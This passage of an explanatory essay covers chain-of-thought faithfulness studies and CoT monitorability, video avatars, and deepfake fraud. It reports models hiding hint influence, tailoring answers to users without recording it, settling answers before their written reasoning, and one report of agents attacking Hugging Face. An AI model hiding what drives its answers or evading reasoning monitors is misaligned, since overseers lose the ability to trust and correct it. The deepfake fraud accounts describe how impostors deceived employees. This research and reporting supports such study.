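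Some designs have no separate source of remarks. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) interleaves reasoning and speech in one stream, generating the next stretch of reasoning while a stretch of speech plays. Mini-Omni-Reasoner, whose notation appeared in the previous section, also interleaves the two. The speech the caller hears is then part of the answer and comes from the network that does the reasoning. The drawback is that the system may commit to the opening of an answer before the reasoning is complete.

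### Written reasoning as a display

Many text models show their chain of thought to users or developers, and readers tend to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. There is more reason to treat it this way than the spoken remarks, because the network takes in each token it generates before generating the next, which makes the text part of the calculation. If a model writes out a long multiplication, for example, later lines can depend on the partial products above them. But the text may omit things that affected the answer and may include steps that had no effect.

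*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can misrepresent the model's computation. First, the model may settle on an answer right after the prompt and then generate a justification for it. Researchers can detect this by planting a known influence and checking whether the text mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with generating more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower the model's accuracy.

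Even when every sentence in a model's reasoning contributes to the calculation, readers may misjudge what each one contributes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted sentences one at a time from the reasoning of two models and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They counted a deleted sentence as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. People picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

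In one example, a runner does 60-metre sprints, and a later sentence gives that length. The earlier sentence that influenced it was "let me break this down step by step". Deleting the sentence that had already given the length made no difference, but the question also gives the length, so the model could have got it from there. The method tests whether a sentence was indispensable, so it can miss sentences that contributed. Still, people who read the text as an account of cause and effect did barely better than chance at picking the influential sentence, even though the problems were simple school arithmetic.

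The misreading matters because visible reasoning can persuade people. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which explanations, even wrong ones, often made a system seem more reliable.

### The hint test

The most common test of written reasoning needs no access to the network's activations. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks the question again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the remark about the professor probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. If the text instead argues for C purely on the merits, it has left out something that mattered. The score is

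faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that changed to match the hint)

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported early results on how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint it used to reach its answer. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Both models are now well behind current ones.

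Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, many of them at graduate level. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer chosen at random. Besides the professor, the hints included a claim that the model had picked this answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. A sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

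Reasoning text acknowledged the stolen answer 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Models with more active weights didn't reliably have higher rates of acknowledging hints.

These percentages depend heavily on how the texts are judged. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the main judge and 97.3% with the second procedure. Much of that gap is probably due to different criteria for what counts, since a text can mention the professor in passing without giving his opinion as the reason for the answer.

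For the same reason, DeepSeek-R1's higher score in Young's test (74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues') shouldn't be read as progress. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model between the tests. The test can also be too harsh. Any added text might tip an unsure model into another answer, and if it moves at random from the right option to one of three wrong ones, it will land on the hinted one a third of the time. The reasoning is then marked down for not mentioning a hint whose content played no part in the answer.

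As a side result, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers, using a rough keyword search. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt asked for a single choice, so the answers may omit the hint because short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a caller who hears only a voice assistant's final answer would usually miss an influence that the written reasoning disclosed.

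### Influences that arrive indirectly

In real use, somebody's email is more likely to influence an answer than a sentence about a professor is. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested such influences on 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with signs of the user's leanings. These signs were either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history. They came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if an assistant had looked them up.

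They then took the answers that sided with the user and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference at all. For every model, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the material came through a tool than in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

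The researchers also calculated how often an answer followed the user's preference with no record of the decision:

unrecorded adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help, and changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points.

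A second judge, from another company, produced higher rates for every model but the same overall pattern, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute numbers. The study doesn't prove that the preference caused each answer, though the researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without it. A user whose assistant reads the inbox before giving advice is in the least favourable condition they tested.

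### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Hint tests reveal omissions, but testing whether the text keeps pace with the model's internal state requires measuring that state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate, partway through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which answer the model would eventually give. They compared the probes with a monitor that read only the text. On easy recall questions, the probes identified the answer far earlier than the monitor did. Stopping the model once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on an easier set of questions and up to 30% on a harder one, at similar accuracy. So on easy questions, the model wrote much of the text after it had in effect settled on its answer.

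If the same is true of the think-aloud system, a caller could hear several remarks about working on a problem after the answer was present in the reasoner's activations.

Boppana and colleagues also found that passages in which the model backtracks or seems to have a sudden insight appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the expected answer. A "wait, that's wrong" in the reasoning is therefore some evidence that the model's internal state changed during that response, though not necessarily at those words. Backtracking is also the behaviour the think-aloud module had the least chance to learn, because its training remarks had to agree with the final answer.

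A model that doesn't mention a hint in its written reasoning isn't always justifying an answer it had already reached. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that two small models sometimes gave the hinted answer when they wrote out their reasoning but not when they answered directly. In those cases the reasoning helped produce the answer, but a monitor could still fail to find the hint's influence in it.

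Explanations can be incomplete and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how useful a model's explanations are by asking a second model to predict the first model's answers to similar questions, once with the explanation and once without. The gain is the difference in accuracy. If the second model were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain would be 8 points. The paper's full title indicates that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour, which they would not do if they only made the answers look good.

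### Can a monitor still use it?

Companies that deploy AI agents have a practical reason to care about reasoning text, because software can scan it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. It differs from faithfulness, because text that misdescribes much of the computation may still reveal a plan to delete someone's files, and a monitor can miss the relevant line in a perfectly faithful text. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how much better a monitor performs with access to the reasoning than with the agent's actions alone.

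Davies and Bearman recount OpenAI's statement that monitoring its agents' reasoning text would probably have caught their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the monitoring had been running. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind says monitoring has also become harder with its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, though the model's reasoning is still legible. This is partly because more capable models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

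Outsiders can't easily track the trend. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and found that none publishes a set of tests covering all three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic each report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. To check any of these figures independently, outsiders would need the raw reasoning text, which developers have reasons to withhold, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

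## Live video avatars

A live video avatar gives a voice assistant a face, which software generates frame by frame during the call. The avatar speaks in time with the voice and may nod while the user is still talking. As with the think-aloud system's spoken remarks, the program that generates the face often isn't the one that works out the answer, so the face may reflect the answering model's internal state only indirectly.

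### From sound to a moving face

The usual method has two stages. A motion network converts the reply's audio into a short list of numbers for each video frame. These numbers set how far the jaw opens, how high the eyebrows are, where the eyes look and how the head tilts. A renderer then draws a particular person's face in that position. According to *DiTaiListener* (Siniukov, 2025), such short lists limit how realistic and expressive the result looks. The system in that paper instead uses a video model to generate the picture directly.

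The two-stage method looks like this in symbols:

m = Motion(a, e),  v = Render(m, p)

Here a is the audio, e is an optional expression setting (such as "concerned"), m is the list of motion numbers, p is a reference picture of the person, and v is the finished video. The audio constrains the lips fairly tightly, because sounds like "b" and "m" require a closed mouth. It constrains the eyebrows and gaze much less, so the network bases those on what people in its training videos tended to do while making similar sounds.

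Suppose the audio and a fixed picture are the only inputs. The face then can't reveal more about the language model's internal state than the audio does, since anyone with the audio could run the same software and get the same range of faces. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

I(state; video) ≤ I(state; audio)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. In a cascade the audio carries only what the text carries, so a caller who hears a plain "eight hours" can't tell from the face that the model nearly chose six.

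If an operator sets the avatar's expression setting to "warm", the face changes while the language model's state stays the same, which fails the second condition of faithfulness. A developer could instead have the language model choose the setting for each sentence. The expression would then be part of the model's output, like a written hedge, and only as accurate as the model's choices.

In its announcement *Phoenix-4*, Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes AI avatars, describes its rendering software as the first real-time model to "generate and control emotional states". Tavus wants the avatar's expressions to suit the meaning of a conversation as well as its sound. But these "emotional states" are part of the avatar's appearance, and nothing in the language model has to correspond to them.

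### Google's Live Avatar

On 24 September 2026, Google added live video avatars to Gemini 3.8 Live, the conversational model it had released nine days earlier. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) promises "near real-time visual presence". Companies can choose a realistic or cartoon-like character from Google's library for jobs such as customer service, and approved companies can also build one from a reference picture. Every avatar carries a watermark.

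Google's Live Avatar software generates mouth movements and expressions to match the speech, according to Mynavi News' *Google、Gemini 3.8 Liveに「Live Avatar」 会話に合わせてリアルタイムで動くアバター* (2026). It supports 97 languages, and the lips and expression adjust if a conversation switches from English to Japanese. This improves the video, but it also means that changing the language can change the face while the answer and the model's confidence in it stay the same. A viewer might mistake the new expression for a change of attitude.

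Live Avatar can also use other software while it talks. In Google's example, a hotel avatar checks a guest in while chatting with them. Suppose the payment system rejects the guest's card while the avatar is describing breakfast. A human receptionist's expression would probably change when they saw the rejection. If the avatar's expression follows only its speech, it will stay pleasant until the avatar mentions the problem.

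A less lifelike display might work better here. The guest would learn more from a small "payment failed" light beside the face, wired to the payment system, than from the face itself.

### How Griffin listens

Tavus's standard product runs a series of specialised programs. Tavus's *Startup Grants Program* describes the sequence: one program interprets the user's video, another determines whose turn it is to speak, a language model produces a response, text-to-speech software voices it, and Phoenix-4 renders the face. The language model therefore supplies only the words of the response.

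Tavus itself criticises this design. In *Griffin*, the 1 October 2026 announcement of its newest system, the company objects that every handoff in a cascade adds delay and loses information. Its chief executive, Hassaan Raza, also complains that a machine may need time to answer while nothing in its face or voice shows that it is working on a response. In effect, he is asking for a display that follows the machine's internal state.

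Griffin replaces the chain with two components. BusinessToday's *Beyond chatbots* calls them Continuous Conversational Modeling, which determines when and how to react, and Audio-Visual Generation, which produces the sound and picture. The first tracks the user's voice and video throughout the call, even while the avatar is speaking. It updates its estimate of what is happening more than once a second, and can then speak, wait, or give a brief sign of attention such as "mm-hm", which linguists call a backchannel.

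The conversation component takes into account how long a silence has lasted to estimate whether the user is thinking or waiting for a reply. The generation component uses these signals to produce synchronised speech and movement, in chunks of 320 milliseconds according to Mediasat. The avatar can therefore nod, change its expression or begin an answer before the user has finished. The generation component starts from a single picture and also generates the hands, the shadows and the background.

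### What a nod tells the speaker

Raza lists "a nod of acknowledgment to signal understanding" among the things people do without thinking. People do nod for that reason, but they also nod to be polite or to encourage a speaker they no longer follow. A nod is therefore weak evidence of comprehension even between people. With an avatar, we also have to ask which component produced the nod and from what input.

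In older cascades, the language model started its reply only after the user had stopped talking. A nod halfway through the user's sentence came from other software and couldn't show that the language model had understood the sentence, because the model hadn't yet processed all of it.

Convincing listening behaviour doesn't require a language model. Siniukov's system generates video of a listener from the speaker's audio and facial movements, and users can customise the reaction, for instance with raised eyebrows. Other research systems use the audio of both people to learn when listeners nod and smile, and some also use the speaker's face so that the avatar can return a smile. A network can learn much of this from the rhythm of speech. Listeners often nod at a short pause or a drop in pitch, which people can hear even in a language they don't speak.

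Griffin's nods could reflect more than pauses in speech, because the component that times them also processes the conversation. Its activations may contain an estimate of whether the user's words made sense, and that estimate may affect the nod. But a nod timed from pauses alone would look the same on screen.

An experimenter could test whether Griffin's nods follow the rhythm of speech or reflect comprehension by playing it pairs of recordings, one containing a sensible request and the other invented words with the same pitch, pace and pauses. If Griffin nodded equally often at both, its nods would be following the rhythm. A subtler test would keep the speech clear but mask one crucial word with noise, then ask Griffin what the speaker had said. If its nods reflect comprehension, they should be rarer in the calls where it gets the answer wrong.

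The size of that difference matters more than whether it exists. Suppose a patient tells an avatar "I'm allergic to penicillin", and the system registers such statements correctly 80% of the time. If the avatar nods after 80% of the statements the system registers and 75% of those it misses, then 100 such statements produce 64 nods after registered statements and 15 after missed ones. A nod raises the probability that the system registered the allergy from 80% to 64/79, or about 81%. The patient has learned almost nothing from the nod, but may now see no need to repeat the warning. A nod after a missed statement has the form of what Danaher calls superficial-state deception.

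The delay before a nod also limits what it can reflect. Griffin-Lite, the preview version, takes 0.43 seconds on average to turn incoming audio into video, and Mediasat notes that this covers only one stage of the system. At an ordinary speaking rate, the user says about one more word in that time. If someone says "cancel the Friday booking, no, Saturday", a nod that appears on "no" can only be a response to the part about Friday.

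### Better at looking attentive than at noticing

*VideoFDB*, by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, presents a test built by the chipmaker NVIDIA of how AI agents handle nonverbal exchanges. It draws on 237 clips of pairs of people on real video calls, covering 11 types of exchange, and uses a language model to score the agents against written criteria. The test scores perception and generation separately, so a system can do well at producing nonverbal signals but badly at responding to the user's.

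| | Griffin-Lite | Humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating nonverbal behaviour | 3.83 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| Perceiving the other person's | 3.73 | 4.20 | 0.47 |

Mediasat reports the scores, which are out of five. Griffin-Lite came close to the human score for producing signals but fell further short on perceiving them. The closest competitor scored 3.44 on perception. The two scales may not be directly comparable, and an automatic judge makes errors. But if the pattern is real, people will tend to overestimate how much Griffin-Lite has noticed, because humans who look attentive usually are paying attention.

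NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* summary describes cruder problems in other systems. Some agents ignored the video altogether, and others described the user's appearance when they should have been talking with the user. An agent that ignores the video might still be able to smile at the right moments by following the user's voice.

A high score for generation also doesn't show that an avatar's expressions faithfully reflect the agent's internal state. The judge can assess whether a nod suits the conversation, but not whether it corresponded to anything inside the agent, so an actor with a good script would also score well.

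### A face connected to the activations

XBot-Omni, a system for humanoid robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT, takes its expressions from further inside the network. It extends the Thinker and Talker design with a third part, the Actor, which moves the body and face. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *XBot-Omni* that gestures based only on the finished speech can miss intentions and details of the scene that the words don't mention. Faces that depend only on audio have the same limit, as described above.

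The Actor's motion generator reads the Talker's activations while the Talker is still producing speech, so it doesn't have to wait for the sound and analyse it again. A separate controller reads the Thinker's activations along with the words of the reply, and derives gesture events from them. An event specifies the kind of gesture, which hand to use, the direction, and the words it belongs with. The generator then picks each small movement, zₜ, from the probabilities

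p(zₜ | earlier movements, Talker activations so far, active gesture events)

Another network generates XBot-Omni's facial expressions. It receives activations from both the Thinker and the Talker, so the face could in principle show doubt that the words don't express.

The connection lets the robot point at what it is talking about. When it says "the apple is right there", the controller passes on the apple's position in three dimensions, and the arm points to it. The gesture has a definite state to match, which is the object the Thinker is referring to. An investigator could swap in the activations from a scene where the reply referred to a cup, keep the spoken words the same, and check whether the arm pointed somewhere else. A bystander can also see whether the robot is pointing at an apple.

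The state that a facial expression should match is harder to name. In one demonstration, the robot conveys shyness through its speech, posture and expression. The Thinker may well represent shyness while composing such a reply, because the reply calls for it, but that is a representation of how the robot should come across. The team trained the Actor on recordings of speech with matching movements, which teach it which movements usually accompany a way of speaking. As with Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, nothing in that training obviously rewards the Actor for showing when the Thinker is in doubt.

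Gu and colleagues measured other qualities. The robot typically begins to move after about half a second. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well gestures convey meaning, scored partly by machine, XBot-Omni averaged 1.38, well above the best rival's 0.61 but less than half of the maximum.

### Passing for a person

Tavus tested whether people could tell that Griffin wasn't human. ASCII.jp (2026) reports that the company recruited participants in the United States and Europe and told them they would be talking to another participant. After a one-minute video call with Griffin-Lite, 26 of 54 people (48%) judged that they had met a real person. Under similar conditions, 1 of 41 people thought Tavus's previous system was a real person. More than half of the participants said it had never occurred to them that they might not be talking to a human. Those who became suspicious usually did so within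 20 seconds.

With 54 people, chance alone could have moved the result a good deal. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.48 ± 0.13

or roughly 35% to 61%. For the older system, a method better suited to very small counts gives a range from under 1% to about 13%. The ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, provided that the two groups of participants were comparable. But the company that sells Griffin ran the test, and an independent repetition would carry more weight.

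Tavus calls this passing a video Turing test. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine, knowing that one is a machine, and has to say which is which. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right half the time, so 50% is the expected score for a perfect imitation. Tavus's participants each met only one caller and had a reason to expect a human. If they would have accepted nearly every real person as human, a perfect imitation would have scored close to 100%. In that case, about half of the participants noticed something wrong within a minute, despite what the company had told them. Mediasat also cautions that the result doesn't show how Griffin would fare with people trying to catch it out.

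The result concerns whether a speaker seems human, not whether its expressions match its internal state. An avatar could pass as human even if its nods were unconnected to comprehension. Nobody would mistake a cartoon fox for a person, but if its ears drooped whenever the model's measured confidence fell, they might reflect the model's state more faithfully than Griffin's nods do.

### What realism does to trust

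Passing for human affects how people interpret an avatar's expressions. Someone who knows that a face is artificial may wonder whether its smile reflects anything internal. The participants who never suspected a machine had no reason to wonder, and probably read its nods as they would a colleague's. Tavus says it is working on ways to tell users that they are talking to an AI before it releases Griffin widely. Users would then know what they were talking to, but not what its nods meant.

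Guesses differ on whether a realistic face makes people trust an AI's answers more. McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*, suggests that people who hate support bots might change their minds once the bots have faces. Engadget's *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents* says the avatars may not be universally popular. The study of spoken fillers described earlier is a reason to be cautious about the stronger claims, because the fillers made an agent seem quicker but not significantly more competent. Lifelike timing might similarly make a call more pleasant without changing how people judge the advice.

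To test whether a face does harm, researchers could give people the same spoken answers, some of them wrong, with a realistic face, a cartoon face or no face, and record which answers they act on. This would be more useful than ratings of trust, which wouldn't settle the question because more trust is good when the answers are right. Suppose people who hear only a voice follow 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while people who also see a realistic face follow 90% and 70%. The face would have increased trust in both kinds of answer but made people worse at telling good advice from bad, because the difference between the two rates would have fallen from 40 percentage points to 20.

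## Faked video and audio of real people

A deepfake is generated or altered audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Software produces the face and voice, as it does for a live avatar, but a deepfake copies a living person, who can be asked whether the recording is genuine. The best-known deepfake fraud cost the British engineering firm Arup about US$25 million in January 2024. It used a video call in which, according to police, everyone but the victim was fake.

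### The Arup call

In mid-January, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, the South China Morning Post reports. It told him to carry out a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, according to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers*. He stopped doubting the request after he joined a video conference and recognised the faces and voices of the finance chief and other colleagues.

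The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature from June 2024, gives the most authoritative account of the call. Police believe the fraudsters made the whole conference in advance, using video clips and recordings of the executive's voice downloaded from the internet. The employee introduced himself when asked but did not otherwise interact with the people on screen. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* recounts that the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and left in a hurry. The fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message.

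The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts within about a week. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. Police received a report on 29 January, according to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*.

Some later versions of the story make the technology sound more impressive. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), a Czech article on AI fraud, says that the fake colleagues answered the employee's questions. The police account contradicts this and is probably more reliable. The fraudsters used a recording, which can't answer questions, and arranged the meeting so that nobody would ask any. A Hong Kong police inspector told The Standard that employees generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that a boss who rushes off leaves them no time to ask for clarification.

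Arup was publicly identified as the victim in May 2024. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes the company's confirmation that the fraudsters used fake voices and images but didn't compromise any internal systems. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering." Out of curiosity, he later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing.

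### A cabinet meeting on Zoom

A fraud in Singapore in 2026 followed much the same plan. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, from an account with the profile photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet. He also received an email request for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Straits of Hormuz, with a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by Wong, that promised repayment within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement.

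He then joined a Zoom call that appeared to include Wong and other officials from Singapore and abroad. Afterwards he transferred at least S$4.9 million. He eventually felt something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, who had sent him nothing.

Police later obtained footage of the call, and the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists signs that it was fake. The speech didn't match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through one account instead of each participant's own. The background was distorted and partly hid the Zoom logo. But the fake prime minister's closing remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance, so the fraudsters had prepared at least part of the video for him. A victim might easily take such a remark as evidence that the prime minister could see him.

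In both cases the fraudsters gave the victim a reason to keep quiet. At Arup it was a "secret" transaction, and in Singapore it was a non-disclosure agreement. The same tactic appears in a US indictment of three men accused of taking more than $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Prosecutors say the scheme usually began with a call in which AI mimicked a chief executive's voice or image, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). The fake executive then referred the employee to supposed lawyers. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, with lines to discourage victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, who could have exposed the fraud by asking the real chief executive.

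### Copying a voice or a face

Voice cloning generates new speech from a sample of someone's voice, as Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker does with the sample in its prompt. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* says that 20 to 30 seconds of audio is enough. A fraudster can either type the words, or speak them and have software change the voice.

A cloned voice can help fraudsters steal large sums without any video. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* describes how fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram's chair at the time received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, then a phone call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. The chair told his finance department to arrange the transfers. The authorities have recovered about €53 million.

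For each frame of a video, face replacement software estimates the expression and head position of the person on camera, draws the target's face to match, and blends it into the picture. With enough computing power, it can do this live.

In a case brought by the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors allege that managers at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary concealed an employee's departure in 2020 and collected his salary until May 2025. When the company's personnel department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the managers allegedly recruited an impostor, and when it asked for a video call, they had him use an AI program to appear with the former employee's face. The impostor could presumably answer questions, which the prepared recording of Arup's finance chief couldn't. His expressions would also have been his own, so if he was nervous, the software could have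 copied signs of it onto the former employee's face.

Some of the usual advice for exposing fakes relies on the limits of this software. Prakash suggests asking the caller to turn their head or pick up a pencil, because the software may draw a profile badly or fail when something crosses the face. A recording would also fail this test, since it can't respond to a request. But live software is improving, so passing the test is becoming weaker evidence that a face is real.

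### How well people spot fakes

A deepfake detector, human or machine, can make two kinds of error: accepting a fake or rejecting something genuine. Someone who calls everything fake will catch every deepfake and be useless. Researchers therefore often use a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine items called fake)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A viewer who judges 70% of fakes and 60% of genuine videos to be fake has a d′ of 0.52 − 0.25, or about 0.27, where zero means no ability to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the viewer is right 55% of the time. If only one video call in a thousand were fake, a call this viewer judged fake would have about a 0.12% chance of being fake, up from 0.1%.

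The meta-analysis *As good as chance* combined 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, that tested people on high-quality deepfakes. Overall, participants did about as well as they would have by guessing. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of 40 studies, found that accuracy varied widely and depended on factors such as the quality of the fake and how familiar viewers were with the person shown. Attempts to improve people's detection had mixed results. The review also found that people and detection software rely on different cues, so combining their judgments might help.

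The Arup employee was fooled despite knowing the colleagues who appeared on the call, and told police that they looked and sounded right. Participants in an experiment know that some of what they see is fake. An employee in an ordinary meeting has no such warning, so laboratory results may overstate how often people would notice a fake. However, an employee can phone someone to check, which most experiments don't allow.

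### Faces that belong to nobody

People can also trust generated faces more than real ones. The Russian news outlet Москва 24 reports two experiments by researchers from Lancaster, Stanford and California. In the first, 169 people judged whether 96 images of faces were real or generated, and were right 58.4% of the time. In the second, a new group rated their trust in each face from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03. Faces from a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, averaged 4.36, and faces from a newer diffusion model averaged 4.70.

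Alexis McGuire, one of the researchers, suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness using different cognitive systems. A psychologist interviewed for the article offers a simpler explanation, that people associate smooth, harmonious features with safety. Either could be true. But the ratings are first impressions of still pictures, so a difference of 0.67 points between diffusion-generated faces and real ones doesn't show how people would act on advice from either.

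A company designing an avatar can choose among thousands of generated faces. If it picks the face that customers trust most, their trust will have nothing to do with how reliable the AI's answers are.

### Judging honesty through an avatar

The experiments so far tested whether people could recognise a fake. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), a paper presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, tested whether altering a speaker's appearance with software affects people's judgments of honesty. In webcam recordings, 80 people each told one true and one false story about someone they knew. The researchers used Microsoft Teams to make two altered versions of each recording. One had smoother skin, better lighting and a virtual background. The other replaced the speaker with an animated character designed to resemble them. These characters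 were obviously artificial, so the study didn't test deepfakes.

Two thousand people in the United States each watched six clips of about 40 seconds. The speaker told the truth in three and lied in three. After each clip, participants said whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were, and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. In the first study, each participant saw all six clips in the same version. In the second, each saw two clips in every version. The table shows trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "moderately".

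| Version | Trust | Confidence | Judged truthful | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same version throughout: original | 0.510 | 0.56 | 59.9% | 52.3% |
| Same version throughout: retouched | 0.504 | 0.57 | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| Same version throughout: avatar | 0.485 | 0.55 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Mixed versions: original | 0.499 | 0.57 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Mixed versions: retouched | 0.477 | 0.556 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
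| Mixed versions: avatar | 0.419 | 0.529 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Trust in avatars fell slightly when participants saw only avatars, and much more when they also saw ordinary video. Confidence fell only in the study that showed both. But the changes in how often people thought the speaker was telling the truth, and in how often they were right, were too small to distinguish from chance.

This result seems to conflict with the study of generated faces, perhaps because artificial faces lose trust mainly when people notice them. Viewers of the Teams avatars could see that they weren't looking at the speaker directly, and several described the avatars as "weird" or "hard to read", whereas many viewers of the generated faces took them for photographs. If this explanation is right, a successful deepfake would not lose trust in this way.

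The steady accuracy fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that seeing a speaker's face hardly helps people spot lies, so replacing the face with an avatar removed little useful information. Still, when participants in the new study were asked about the last clip, 42.1% of those who saw the original video said that gaze and eye contact had influenced them, compared with 17.2% of those who saw an avatar. Those who saw an avatar more often cited tone of voice (41.6%, compared with 20.1%) and how fluently the speaker talked (51.6%, compared with 33.3%).

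As a rough check, the bonus payments show little sign of a group of gifted lie detectors among the 2,000 participants. Participants earned an extra $2 if they judged at least five of the six clips correctly, and 289 did. About 219 would have earned it if everyone had guessed, and about 280 if everyone had a 53% chance of judging each clip correctly.

Navajas Fernández and colleagues say the results contradict the theory that liars' faces reveal their internal state. I'm more cautious, because viewers' accuracy started at 52% to 54% and could fall only a few points before reaching chance, and the experiment could miss a change of one or two points. The speakers also had little at stake, were strangers to the viewers, and couldn't be questioned. The results do suggest that people's confidence in their ability to read someone is a poor guide to whether they can, since confidence fell in the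 mixed study but accuracy did not.

### Signatures and watermarks

Since people can't reliably recognise fakes by looking, engineers have tried to attach evidence of origin, called provenance, to the recording. One approach adds a signed record to the file, and another hides a signal in the picture or sound.

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program first calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a record together with statements about the file, such as which device made it and whether AI was involved. It then signs the record with a secret key:

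signature = Sign(secret key, record containing Hash(video))

A viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If both checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the video since.

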